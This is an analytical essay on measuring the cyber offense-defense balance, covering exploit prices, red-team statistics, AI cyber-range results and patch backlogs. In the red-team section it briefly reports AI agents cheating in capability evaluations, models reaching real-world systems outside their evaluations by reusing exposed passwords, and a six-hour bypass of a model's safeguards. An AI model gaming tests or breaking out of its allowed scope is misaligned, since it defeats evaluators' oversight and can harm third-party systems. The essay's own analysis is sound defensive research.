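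Bounties and contest prizes also leave out the value of secrecy. Many researchers will accept less money to report a flaw to the software's maker, because the payment is legal, they get public credit, and they have no customer to support afterward. In October 2026, the security company XBOW used a public AI model to build a three-bug chain against the Chrome browser. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) valued the chain at $250,000, while Crowdfense lists a price of $2 million to $3 million for a full Chrome chain. The two chains may not be equivalent, but much of the gap is probably payment for keeping the flaws secret from the maker.

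### Why price is not the cost of an attack

In 2007 the security researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Linux was equally hard to attack in all three cases, and the bids differed because the buyers wanted different things.

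Demand can raise prices without any change in security. Operation Zero gave "high demand on the market" as its reason for the 2023 increase and didn't mention improved phone security.

Sanctions and legal risk also affect prices. A Russian broker has to offer enough to compensate sellers for the difficulty of moving the money and the chance of prison. Williams was sentenced to seven years and three months. In February 2026 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, sanctioned Operation Zero in a listing that also names Advanced Security Solutions. If both now raise their offers, the increase may reflect these risks rather than any change in phone security.

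Exclusivity also raises an exploit's price, because each additional user makes discovery more likely, but it is hard to enforce. Williams, for example, found out that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

Resale creates the largest gap between an exploit's price and the cost of an attack. Trenchant could sell the same tool to several governments, and Williams estimated that the theft of just two of the tools had cost the company $35 million, nearly nine times what all eight contracts promised him. Resale also lowers the cost per victim. Under a leaked 2016 price list from NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, a government paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten phones, or $115,000 per phone. A hundred more phones cost another $800,000, which brought the average down to about $17,700. In the same month, Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for a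 single iPhone exploit.

### Price per month of access

An exploit stops working when its target installs a patch, so its price means little without its expected lifetime. A $2 million exploit costs about $167,000 per month of access if it lasts 12 months, but $2 million if it lasts only one month. Buyers have to guess the lifetime in advance. Ellis thinks an older lifetime estimate of almost seven years is almost certainly too long for 2026.

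Williams's last contract gives a rare real example. It provided for $300,000 at the start and two later payments of $100,000, the last about three months after signing. If the exploit had worked for only those three months, access would have cost about $167,000 a month, coincidentally the same as in the earlier example. If it had worked for longer, the monthly cost would have been lower.

Published prices don't account for how long an exploit will keep working, which matters more as AI speeds up the search for flaws. XBOW needed six days for its Chrome chain. In May 2026, three people at the security firm Calif used Mythos Preview to get past a memory protection that Apple had spent five years developing, according to 程 (2026), in *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线*. They needed five days to take full control of a Mac on which they already had limited access. At that speed, experts should be able to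 supply exploits more cheaply, but software makers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws. D'Antoine uses the term "half-day" for an exploit that is still secret but targets code that AI models are searching so heavily that buyers have to assume it will soon stop working.

Both changes push prices down, and for defenders they mean opposite things. Suppose the price of the $2 million exploit falls to $167,000:

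| Reason for the fall | Price | Working life | Price per month of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $2,000,000 | 12 months | $167,000 |
| Faster repair | $167,000 | 1 month | $167,000 |
| Cheaper supply | $167,000 | 12 months | $13,900 |

With faster repair, the attacker pays as much per month as before but has to find a new exploit every month. If building one still costs close to $2 million, no researcher will sell at $167,000, and the attacker must pay far more or go without. With cheaper supply, the old budget buys twelve times as much access. The price list alone therefore doesn't show whether defenders or attackers have gained.

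Both will probably happen at once. With an exploit that costs $50,000 and lasts a month, access costs less than a third of what it did at the start, even though the maker now repairs flaws twelve times as fast. D'Antoine expects the market for half-days to swing quickly between oversupply and shortage, so a single month's price would be a poor guide.

Contract terms could help separate the two causes. A buyer who expects quick repair should hold back more of the money until the exploit has kept working for a while. The available contracts show no such change up to mid-2025. Williams's last deal paid 60 percent upfront and 20 percent in each of two later installments. The spyware company Hacking Team agreed to the same split in 2015 for an Adobe Flash exploit. But these are only two contracts, both predate the AI advances of 2026, and such terms usually become public only through a leak or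 a trial.

Falling bounties are no easier to interpret. The cloud software maker Nextcloud suspended its program in April 2026, and GitHub sharply cut its public rewards in July. The cause was probably a flood of worthless AI-written reports, rather than flaws becoming cheap. The founder of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 20 reports in the first three weeks of the year, and none described a real vulnerability. Apple responded to the flood by limiting how many open reports each researcher could have, but MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) still lists the top award at $2 million.

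### What prices say about weak targets

Prices seem to roughly follow difficulty. TrendAI found that brokers pay far less for flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organization to the internet, than for phone exploit chains. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded an asking price of $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a program that runs many government websites. Crowdfense's $7 million iPhone offer is almost ninety times higher. Some of that difference must be due to Apple's security, but iPhones are also more valuable targets than a town council's website because heads of state carry them.

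Exploit listings on criminal forums mostly show which products are common. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE of listings from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the listings. The website software WordPress accounted for 15 percent, mainly because of add-ons by other developers. Some deals closed in under six hours. The researchers didn't confirm that the exploits worked as advertised.

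The price of a zero-day usually overstates what it costs to break into a badly defended organization, because attackers have cheaper ways in. I-Soon charged about $55,000 to break into Vietnam's economy ministry. Criminals can also buy ready-made access to a company's network. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports higher asking prices for such access in the second half of 2025, but the sellers had also moved toward larger and richer victims. The average price could therefore have risen without any company becoming harder to enter, even though higher prices would be a sign of better defense under the scarcity argument.

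Criminals also buy exploits for already known vulnerabilities, and TrendAI found lasting demand for them between January 2023 and January 2026. One seller in Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) wanted $11,000 for a flaw that supposedly affected more than 1,000 systems, or about $11 per system. Attackers may soon not need sellers, since Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) reports that a freely downloadable AI model built exploits for already patched flaws at a median cost of about $25. Attackers can target a hospital that is months behind on its updates at prices like these, so the hospital would be no safer if Crowdfense doubled its offer for iPhone exploits.

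## Red-team success rates

Red teams provide more direct evidence than exploit prices because they attack the defense itself and count how often they get through. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. How far that result applies to real networks depends on the test's design.

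### What goes into a success rate

A red team's success rate depends on the target, the rules, the budget, the attackers' skill, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Changing any of these can raise or lower the rate substantially, even if the defense stays the same.

The choice of target alone can make a strong attacker look weak. FrontierCyber, a test described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, has models attack current commercial products with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found 166 exploitable flaws in Linux for OpenAI, solved only 14 percent of the tasks the testers rated easy. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 63 percent.

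Red-team rules usually forbid things that real attackers do, such as bribing an employee or knocking a service offline. AI agents don't always follow the rules. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model succeeded before they count the success. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The evaluations weren't designed to score these break-ins, but the break-ins are arguably better evidence about real defenses than the scores are.

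Budget and skill limit what attackers can try. Skill matters less than it used to, if RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* is right.

More attempts make an estimate more precise, but they also raise the result if the red team counts a target as beaten after a single success. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of working at least once in 20 tries. The definition of success can matter even more. An attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI uses, takes 32 steps. A model that completes 31 of them scores zero if only a finished attack counts and 97 percent if each step counts.

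### Three ways to report the result

Most red teams report the share of attempts that succeed. Tests of AI safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping criminals, sometimes report the effort until the first success instead. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports six hours for AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Hours are easier than percentages to turn into a cost, but a first success is a single event that depends heavily on luck. If successes arrive at random at a steady average rate, one success after six hours is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from 1.6 to about 240 hours, so another equally skilled team might need less than an afternoon or several weeks.

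A curve of success rate against budget is more informative than either number. Suppose a red team tests two ways of securing company networks, A and B, each on many companies, and spends its full budget on every attempt.

| Budget per attempt | Success against A | Cost per success, A | Success against B | Cost per success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | $50 | 2% | $500 |
| $100 | 30% | $333 | 30% | $333 |
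| $1,000 | 32% | $3,125 | 90% | $1,111 |
| $10,000 | 33% | $30,303 | 100% | $10,000 |

A red team that tried only $100 attacks would report a 30 percent success rate against both A and B. The full curves show that about a third of the networks using A have a weakness that is cheap to exploit, while the rest withstand even expensive attacks. B slows every attacker down but doesn't stop any who have $10,000. A criminal who will take any victim would therefore prefer to attack companies that use A, at $50 per break-in, while an intelligence service that wants a particular company's files would prefer that the company use B. The curve also gives the attacker's cost in the ratio R, which a single percentage cannot.

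AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that testing at a single token budget can miss much of what a model can do. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a test that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A laboratory that capped its runs at 10 million could have repeated that test many times without seeing a success. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the attacker can do.

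A fixed token budget also distorts trends. AISI estimates how long a task the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of an expert's time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted that estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the past year's growth about 60 percent steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A defender who watches only the low-budget score will underestimate how strong attackers are and how fast they are improving. Extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, as an attacker usually can by seeing whether an exploit has worked.

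### When every attempt fails

A red team that never gets in has not shown that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

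| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A bank that has withstood 300 red-team attempts and faces 10,000 real attacks a year can't rule out about 100 break-ins a year. A defense that lets in one attack in 200 would have a 22 percent chance of stopping all 300 attempts, but would then let in about 50 real attacks a year.

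The approximation is too crude when there are only a few attempts. In *Cybersecurity AI*, agents failed all four times against one type of database flaw. The approximation would give an upper bound of 75 percent on the success rate, while the paper's more exact method gives 49 percent. With either method, four failures provide very little evidence about whether the flaw is hard to exploit.

The bank would need 30,000 clean attempts to get the bound down to one break-in a year. No human team could make that many, but AI agents could, for $1.5 million at $50 a run. However, repeated runs of one model are not independent attempts.

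### Why real attackers don't fit the formula

Suppose the bank's 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 methods. If the method decides the outcome, they provide only as much evidence as 30 attempts, and the bound rises to 10 percent, or 1,000 break-ins a year. Repeated runs of a single AI model have this weakness because they share training and are likely to miss the same things.

The formula also assumes that the test attempts are a random sample of future attacks, but real attackers look for the weakest way in and change their approach when it fails. They also benefit from each other's work. RAND observed one AI model using the progress another model had already made against the same system, which saved time and money.

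Attackers copy whatever works, so successes tend to come in clusters. An average of 100 break-ins a year could mean roughly 100 every year, or a 1 percent chance each year that somebody discovers a method that works all 10,000 times. The second case could destroy the bank, and a red team would learn nothing about the method from 300 attempts that never used it. In some domains, such as the screening of DNA orders, a single success is intolerable, so even the last row of the table offers little reassurance.

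The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because many of the 10,000 real attacks will be crude automated probes, far weaker than anything a professional red team would try.

### When AI teams attack and defend

Most red-team tests of AI don't include a defender, but the 2025 contests in *Cybersecurity AI* did. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, both based on the model Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator password for its machine, while the attacking agent had only the address of its target.

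| Definition of success | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders appear to have a clear lead in the first two rows, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). That lead disappeared when services had to keep running, because 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost availability during the match. Agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as the one for remote login. With that requirement, attackers were ahead by two teams out of 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81).

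The data are too imprecise to support the paper's description of this result as near parity. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers', so either side could have a substantial advantage.

The attack and defense rates also measure different things. A defender scored by patching one flaw, and nobody knew how many others the machine had. Another reasonable definition of successful defense is keeping attackers out, which gives defense its best figure, 72 percent (33 of 46 machines). Weak attacks probably account for much of that. Only one team took full control of a machine, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents when they got stuck. The contests mostly show what a 2025 model could do in 15 minutes.

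### Simulated networks in 2026

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, give the attacker far more time. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

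Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. The 95 percent interval is about 6 to 51 percent for two successes in ten, and about 11 to 60 percent for three. But one success is enough to support the article's main point, that a second company had a model that could complete the attack.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The designers had also built an attack route into each network, which guaranteed that an attack was possible.

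Zero Energy, the network in the December report, has stronger security controls and no planted route, so any way in is one its builders didn't intend. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

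The calculation for a clean record also works in reverse, so twelve successes without a failure imply a success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only to this network and to runs that finished. A defender who had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded a perfect score, and the next model would have made that score worthless. This is one reason to test defenses with models that attackers can't yet obtain.

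AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. An ordinary customer would have to get past them first, which makes an attack more work. Judging by the six hours it took to do this for GPT-5.5, the extra work is probably modest for a skilled attacker, particularly one who can reuse the bypass.

### From a capable model to a shifted balance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design of AISI's networks, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title fairly describes the result, but a step change in offensive capability shifts the balance toward attackers only if defenders gain less from the same models.

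Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has argued that defenders gain less from AI than attackers do because they can't yet use it as freely. Martin, who reported the argument in September, added that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. AI had become much better at hacking by then, but the evidence on whether it favored attackers or defenders was mixed.

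An experiment could test whether a new model shifts the balance between offense and defense. Attackers would try to breach the same defended network with and without the model, against defenders with and without it. The balance has shifted toward offense if attackers succeed more often when both sides have the model than when neither does. A test in which a model attacks a passive target covers only part of one of these four combinations.

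In November 2026 the AI company Reflection included shifts in the offense-defense balance in its definition of risk. Its first model, Beam, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", which means that the model causes no material shift in that balance and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open-weight models.

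The main evidence is a set of 50 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. Only one other model matched or beat it on the 14 hard ones. It failed the single expert challenge. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50.

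These results suggest that Beam is about as capable as similar models, but they are weak evidence about the balance between offense and defense, since no challenge had a defender. Even the capability estimate is imprecise, because with only 50 challenges, a score of 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 37 to 63 percent. Reflection acknowledges that a better harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, could raise the score substantially. That is plausible because Beam failed five easy challenges, while most similar models solved nearly all the easy ones, yet it did better than most on the hard ones.

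Reflection also based the rating on "broader societal factors", including the benefit of an open release to defenders. Any judgment about the balance between offense and defense should include that benefit, but none of the 50 challenges measures it.

The comparison with other open models creates a further problem, because those models keep improving. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, though it cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps. If they do, models that can solve Zero Energy could be free to download in the first half of 2027, and a new release with that ability could still be rated "Limited". If ten releases in a row each solved two more of the 50 challenges than the one before, all ten could be rated "Limited" while the number solved rose from 20 to 40.

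The standard makes sense for its original purpose, because withholding a model achieves little if criminals can already download an equally capable one. Beam may well deserve its rating, but many models with the same rating would not show that the balance between offense and defense had stayed the same.

### What a break-in proves

A red team's successes are its most conclusive results. One break-in proves that a defense fails against an attacker with the red team's skill and budget, and the defender usually learns what to repair. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, then fixed several real ones.

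A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a better attack may exist that the red team never tried. But a successful attack doesn't prove that the target is impossible to defend. The fall of Zero Energy showed that one set of controls was inadequate, and a better set might have held. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) makes both points about tests that use trained AI attackers, and offers a mathematical alternative. Its method proves whether the defender of a simplified model network has a strategy that avoids a specified disaster, whatever the attacker does within stated limits. The proof covers only the attackers that the model allows, and the result also depends on which disaster is specified. All five networks in the paper passed, yet on one of them fewer than a quarter of the machines, on average, remained uncompromised under attack.

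## Time to exploit and time to patch

A red team's break-in helps the defender only if someone repairs the flaw before a real attacker uses it. Security companies have measured for years how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly organizations patch them, and the latest figures look bad for defenders. In 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of about seven days before the patch came out, while organizations took a median of 43 days to finish installing urgent patches. But the two figures measure different intervals, and neither shows how long a typical machine was in danger.

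### The life of a flaw

A programmer introduces a flaw, often years before anyone notices it. Someone then finds it and reports it to the software's maker. The maker writes a repair and releases it in an update, which customers may or may not install. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any point after they learn of it, which may be before the maker hears of it or long after the repair is out.

Published reports use names like "time to patch" for different stretches of a flaw's life. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in hospital software on June 1 and reports it on June 3. The maker adds a fix to its public source code on June 17 and releases it to customers on June 24. An attacker who reads the source code has a working exploit by June 19 and uses it on June 20. One hospital's scanner detects the flaw on June 27, and its staff update the last machine on August 6.

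| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-patch (repair written) | Report to the maker, June 3 | Repair in the source code, June 17 | 14 days |
| Patch gap | Repair in the source code, June 17 | Release to customers, June 24 | 7 days |
| Time-to-exploit | Release to customers, June 24 | First known attack, June 20 | −4 days |
| Time-to-patch (repair installed) | Detection by the hospital, June 27 | Last machine updated, August 6 | 40 days |
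| Exposure window of the last machine | Working exploit, June 19 | Machine updated, August 6 | 48 days |

The exposure window matters most to the hospital. It is also the hardest interval to measure, because attackers don't announce when they have a working exploit.

### How the average became negative

The best-known time-to-exploit figures come from Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, cite averages of 63 days for 2018 and five days for 2023. The average then fell below zero, to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

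The average time from patch to attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch, because a few very early attacks pull it down. Suppose attackers exploited five flaws in a year, two of them 60 and 20 days before the patch and the other three 5, 15 and 25 days after it. The average is −7 days, but the median is +5, and a customer who installed every patch within four days would have avoided three of the five attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes exploitation before a patch as routine, which may be true, but an average of −7 days doesn't prove it.

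The average can also fall without any attacker working faster. Suppose attacks on zero-days always begin 30 days before the patch, and all other attacks begin 30 days after it. If zero-days make up 40 percent of the exploited flaws, the average is +6 days. If they make up 60 percent, it is −6. A similar shift may have lowered the real average. Healey and Jain cite Google figures in which zero-days rose from about 62 percent of exploited flaws in 2020 to 70 percent in 2023.

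The average time to exploit includes only flaws that are known to have been attacked. If software makers patched five times as many flaws next year and attackers exploited the same number just as quickly, the average would stay the same. Better investigation lowers the average by uncovering earlier attacks. Criminals sent extortion emails to users of Oracle's business software in September 2025, but Mandiant found evidence of break-ins from August. A less careful investigation would have recorded a later date for the first attack.

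The first attack may also do only part of the damage. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before a patch existed, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July 2025. Time-to-exploit records only the earliest attack, so it misses the three later groups, which customers could have kept out by patching promptly.

### How long installation takes

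Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) measures how quickly organizations patch flaws that a US government catalog lists as already used by attackers. Organizations have more reason to patch these quickly than any others, yet the median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organizations fully patched fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. According to CyberScoop, the data cover more than 13,000 organizations and measure time from when an organization detects the flaw.

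Those organizations may have been working as hard as before. CISO Platform reports that the median organization had 16 of these flaws to repair, up from 11 a year earlier. Multiplying each number by the share repaired gives about four repairs in both years. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that the work grew while the capacity to do it stayed flat. Attackers' use of AI probably wasn't the cause, because Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

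The 43-day and 26 percent figures are hard to reconcile. If organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws, the median flaw was still open at the end of the year. The 43-day figure must therefore either exclude unfinished repairs or measure something smaller, such as repairs to individual machines.

It is tempting to subtract −7 from 43 and conclude that organizations were exposed for 50 days. But one clock starts at the patch's release and the other at detection. One figure is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different sets of flaws. The subtraction would fail even if all of that matched, because a machine that gets its repair before the exploit exists has an exposure of zero:

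exposure window = day of repair − day a working exploit exists (or zero, if the repair comes first)

Suppose a company installs two patches, each ten days after its release. Attackers have an exploit for the first flaw 60 days before its patch is released, and one for the second flaw 60 days after. The average time-to-exploit is zero and the average installation time is ten days, so subtracting one from the other gives an exposure of ten days. But the company is exposed to the first flaw for 70 days and to the second for none, an average of 35 days.

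### Hurried attackers or late defenders

Healey and Jain count the fall from 63 days to five as a good sign. If defenders install patches quickly, attackers have to use a new flaw at once or lose the chance. They say only that faster patching "perhaps" caused the fall, but they offer some evidence. Cobalt, which tests its clients' security, found that the median time to resolve serious flaws dropped from 112 days in 2017 to 37.

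Others think defenders are running short of time to patch. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares attacks that come before a patch to a debt that falls due early. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) similarly concludes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind, based on more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's report.

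A negative average is consistent with Healey and Jain's explanation. They expect successful defense to produce more zero-day attacks, since attackers who can't rely on old flaws need new ones. But their explanation also requires defenders to have become faster at installing patches, and Verizon found the opposite in the latest year. That finding is weak evidence about 2018 to 2023, when most of the fall took place. Cobalt and Verizon could also both be right, because fixing what a hired tester found is a different job from installing a vendor's update on every machine.

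Faster patching can raise or lower time-to-exploit. If customers install patches sooner, attackers have to hurry, and time-to-exploit falls. But it is counted from the patch's release, so it rises if makers release patches sooner. An attack on June 20 counts as −4 days if the maker released the patch on June 24, but as +2 if the maker released it on June 18.

Better data could settle the dispute. Researchers would need to know what share of machines were patched at fixed intervals after a patch's release, such as seven and 30 days, and compare similar flaws from each year. They would also need the number of victims per exploit and the age of the flaws that attackers use. If fast defenders are forcing attackers to hurry, the patched share should be rising, each exploit should reach fewer victims, and attackers should be abandoning old flaws. If attackers have simply become faster, the patched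 share will be flat or falling and old flaws will keep working. CISO Platform reports that even strong security programs leave 60 to 70 percent of cases open after seven days. If that figure was 90 percent in 2018, Healey and Jain have a good case. Without the earlier figure, the pessimistic reading fits 2025 slightly better.

### Project Glasswing and unfinished repairs

In 2026, writing patches became a second bottleneck. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its partners access to its model Mythos Preview. The company also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report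 flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

The two-week average covers only finished repairs, so it leaves out 455 of the 530 flaws and is skewed toward those that were quick to fix. If the 455 open flaws had already waited 30 days on average, the average for all 530 would be at least 28 days. If each of them ends up taking 90 days, it will be 79. Nobody could calculate the median in May, because that requires half the repairs to be finished and maintainers had finished only 14 percent.

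Statisticians handle unfinished cases with a survival curve, which shows the share still open after each week. Suppose maintainers receive 100 reports and repair ten of the flaws within a week, so 90 percent are still open. Only 54 of the remaining 90 were reported at least two weeks ago, and maintainers repair six of those in the second week. The share still open after two weeks is then 0.90 × 48/54, or 80 percent. Every report counts for as long as it has been open, so slow repairs aren't left out. Abbasi's analysis uses such a curve for installation times, and Anthropic could publish one for repairs.

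Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that the company's policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw, and Anthropic expected many patches soon. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing the fixes. Maintainers were also already overloaded.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw puts the software's users at risk, but this left outsiders unable to check the figures.

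Later counts can be used to test Anthropic's first reason. Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, recorded the totals on the project's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on November 2. These totals include flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the 530 and 75.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
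| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, more than 90 days had passed since every report in the May column. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws would still have had no known patch. The true share may be somewhat lower, because some of the May reports may have been duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had removed many duplicates from the November totals. Still, the early date can't have been the main reason for the low count. Overload is more likely, though unannounced repairs probably account for some of the gap.

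The dashboard partly addresses Schneier's complaint. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance, so anyone can later check that the company hasn't altered the details. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those reports may be false alarms. The security company VulnCheck found the disclosure schedule hard to follow because the 90-day rule has extensions and broad exceptions.

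### Why the backlog grows

A backlog grows whenever flaws arrive faster than people repair them, even if each repair is quick:

new backlog = old backlog + flaws reported − flaws patched

The dashboard's November backlog was 1,499 + 3,491 − 532 = 4,458 reports. Anthropic added about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports came in. But the percentage patched doubled over the same period, so anyone following only that figure would have seen steady improvement.

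Patch installation also grew more slowly than the need for it. Security Point Break (2026) cites Verizon figures that count each flaw once for every place it appears. By that count, organizations proactively fixed 63.7 million cases in 2025, about 30 percent more than the year before, but the total number of cases rose by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million.

Backlog is less misleading than average repair time, but it counts a trivial flaw the same as a critical one and includes flaws that maintainers have good reason never to fix. It also depends on how many flaws people choose to report. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet disclosed. Reporting them more slowly would have kept the maintainers' backlog down but left the software just as vulnerable.

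Too few flaws get repaired, partly because too few people are available to repair them. In three weeks, companies that used an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws. They could assign staff to the work, while many open-source projects have hardly anyone to assign. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a study of widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94 percent of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90 percent of the code added in a year. OpenAI now pays security researchers to check reports and prepare patches for such projects. A first five-day effort turned up hundreds of issues, but the projects accepted only dozens of patches in that time. Money can probably speed up repair a good deal, but whether repair can keep up with discovery depends on how fast discovery grows.

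### Attacks derived from patches

A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the code before and after the change, work out the mistake and attack anyone who hasn't updated. People have done this for decades, but it used to take skill and speed. With open-source software, attackers may not have to wait for the release, because the fix often appears in the public code first.

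To test how well a freely downloadable model could exploit that delay, the research organization Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

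The $1,000 excludes most of the preparation, since Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox experiments. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat that failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also make no claim about how such models affect the overall balance between offense and defense.

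The experiment shows another problem with time-to-exploit. An attack that uses a published but unreleased repair comes before the patch's release, so its time-to-exploit is negative, like that of an attack by someone who found the flaw independently. Defenders can prevent the first kind of attack by hiding repairs until release or by releasing them sooner, but to prevent the second, they have to find the flaw before the attacker does. A more negative average in 2026 could come from either kind.

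In October 2026, Mozilla acknowledged seeing signs that GLM 5.3 could use some of its fixes to build exploits for bugs that stronger models had found, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026). A defender's early access to a strong model can therefore help attackers who have only weaker ones, if the fixes become public before users have them.

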